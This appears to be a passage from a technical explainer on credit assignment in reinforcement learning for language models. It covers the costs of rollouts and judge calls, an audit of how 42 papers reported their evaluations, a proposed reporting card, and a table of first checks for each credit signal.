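Whether one method is more sample-efficient than another depends on what is counted as a sample. Suppose method A reaches a target in 1,000 episodes, while method B needs 400 but runs four extra rollouts for each. B is 2.5 times as efficient in episodes, but it uses 400 × 5 = 2,000 rollouts. If an extra rollout takes as many environment steps as an episode on average, B takes twice as many steps as A. B is then the better choice only if real episodes are scarce, for example when they need a physical robot and the extra rollouts run in a simulator.

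A uses 1,000 episodes and B uses 400 episodes plus 1,600 extra rollouts, so B takes less computation if an extra rollout takes less than three-eighths as much as an episode. Starting rollouts partway through a task reduces the computation, but restoring the environment can add to it. Zhang notes that resetting an agent's environment can take from seconds to minutes. Running the extra rollouts in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

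The designer should also count judge calls, labelling and the continuations used to check the signal. If B used an AI judge with three votes on each of 20 turns per episode, its 400 episodes would need 24,000 calls. Having two people each label 500 turns at a minute per turn would take about 17 person-hours, though later training runs may also use the labels.

CARL, a method in Zhang's survey that updates only on the actions where the agent is most uncertain, matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates. But Zhang points out that this doesn't mean it needed 72% fewer rollouts. He also found no systematic study of whether a fixed amount of computation is better used for more rollouts or for more precise credit assignment. He expects precise credit assignment to become more worthwhile as tasks get longer.

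### What 42 papers reported

Zhang examined what 42 papers on credit assignment for language models reported about their own tests:

| Item | Papers, of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that credits whole attempts | 40 |
| Test isolating the credit assignment part | 39 |
| Fully equal model, data and budget | 19 |
| Cost of credit assignment in direct figures | 21 |
| Variation between repeated training runs | 10 |

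Nearly all the papers had a baseline, but fewer than half made the comparison fully equal, and another 21 made it partly equal. Half of the papers reported no measure of uncertainty, and seven repeated only the evaluation. Repeated training was especially rare in work on reasoning, where one of 15 papers reported it, compared with nine of 27 for agents. Zhang didn't choose the papers at random, so these figures may not hold for the whole field, and the absence of one of these checks doesn't show that a method fails.

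He proposes that researchers fill in a card for each claim about credit. The example here is for an AI judge that scores a coding agent's turns:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What receives credit, and compared with what | One turn, compared with the policy's average turn |
| State before the action | Text, files and running programs, all restored |
| Source of the evidence | Judge's scores, with real continuations for 200 turns |
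| What happens afterwards | Present policy, at most 50 turns, scored by hidden tests |
| Uncertainty, and what would refute the claim | 20 continuations per point; refuted if the correlation is below 0.4 |
| Use in training | Added to the outcome advantage with a weight of 0.5 |

The card is meant to stop researchers from claiming more than their evidence supports. Restored runs can support a causal claim, but logged attempts can support one only under further assumptions. A judge's scores alone support only a claim about prediction, though a score that only predicts success may still be useful for training. Zhang acknowledges that no independent researchers have yet tested whether the card works in practice.

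### Choosing a first check

Different signals tend to fail in different ways, so the most useful first check depends on the signal:

| Signal | What it needs | Main cost | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written potential | A measure of progress | Designer's time | Do all final states have a potential of zero? |
| Divided final reward | Varied successes and failures | Training a return model | Does the model predict the returns of new episodes? |
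| Continuations | A state the designer can restore | Extra rollouts | Do identical restarts succeed equally often? |
| Repeated states | Situations that recur across attempts | Very little | How many steps have a match? |
| Human preferences | People who understand the task | Labelling time | Do two people prefer the same clips? |
| Process reward model | Step labels or known answers | Labels and scoring | Does it find mistakes in the current policy's solutions? |
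| AI judge | A clear rubric | Calls for every turn | Does it agree with people on randomly chosen turns? |
| Better-informed teacher | A stronger model or a useful hint | One teacher pass per attempt | Do successes outscore failures on the same task? |
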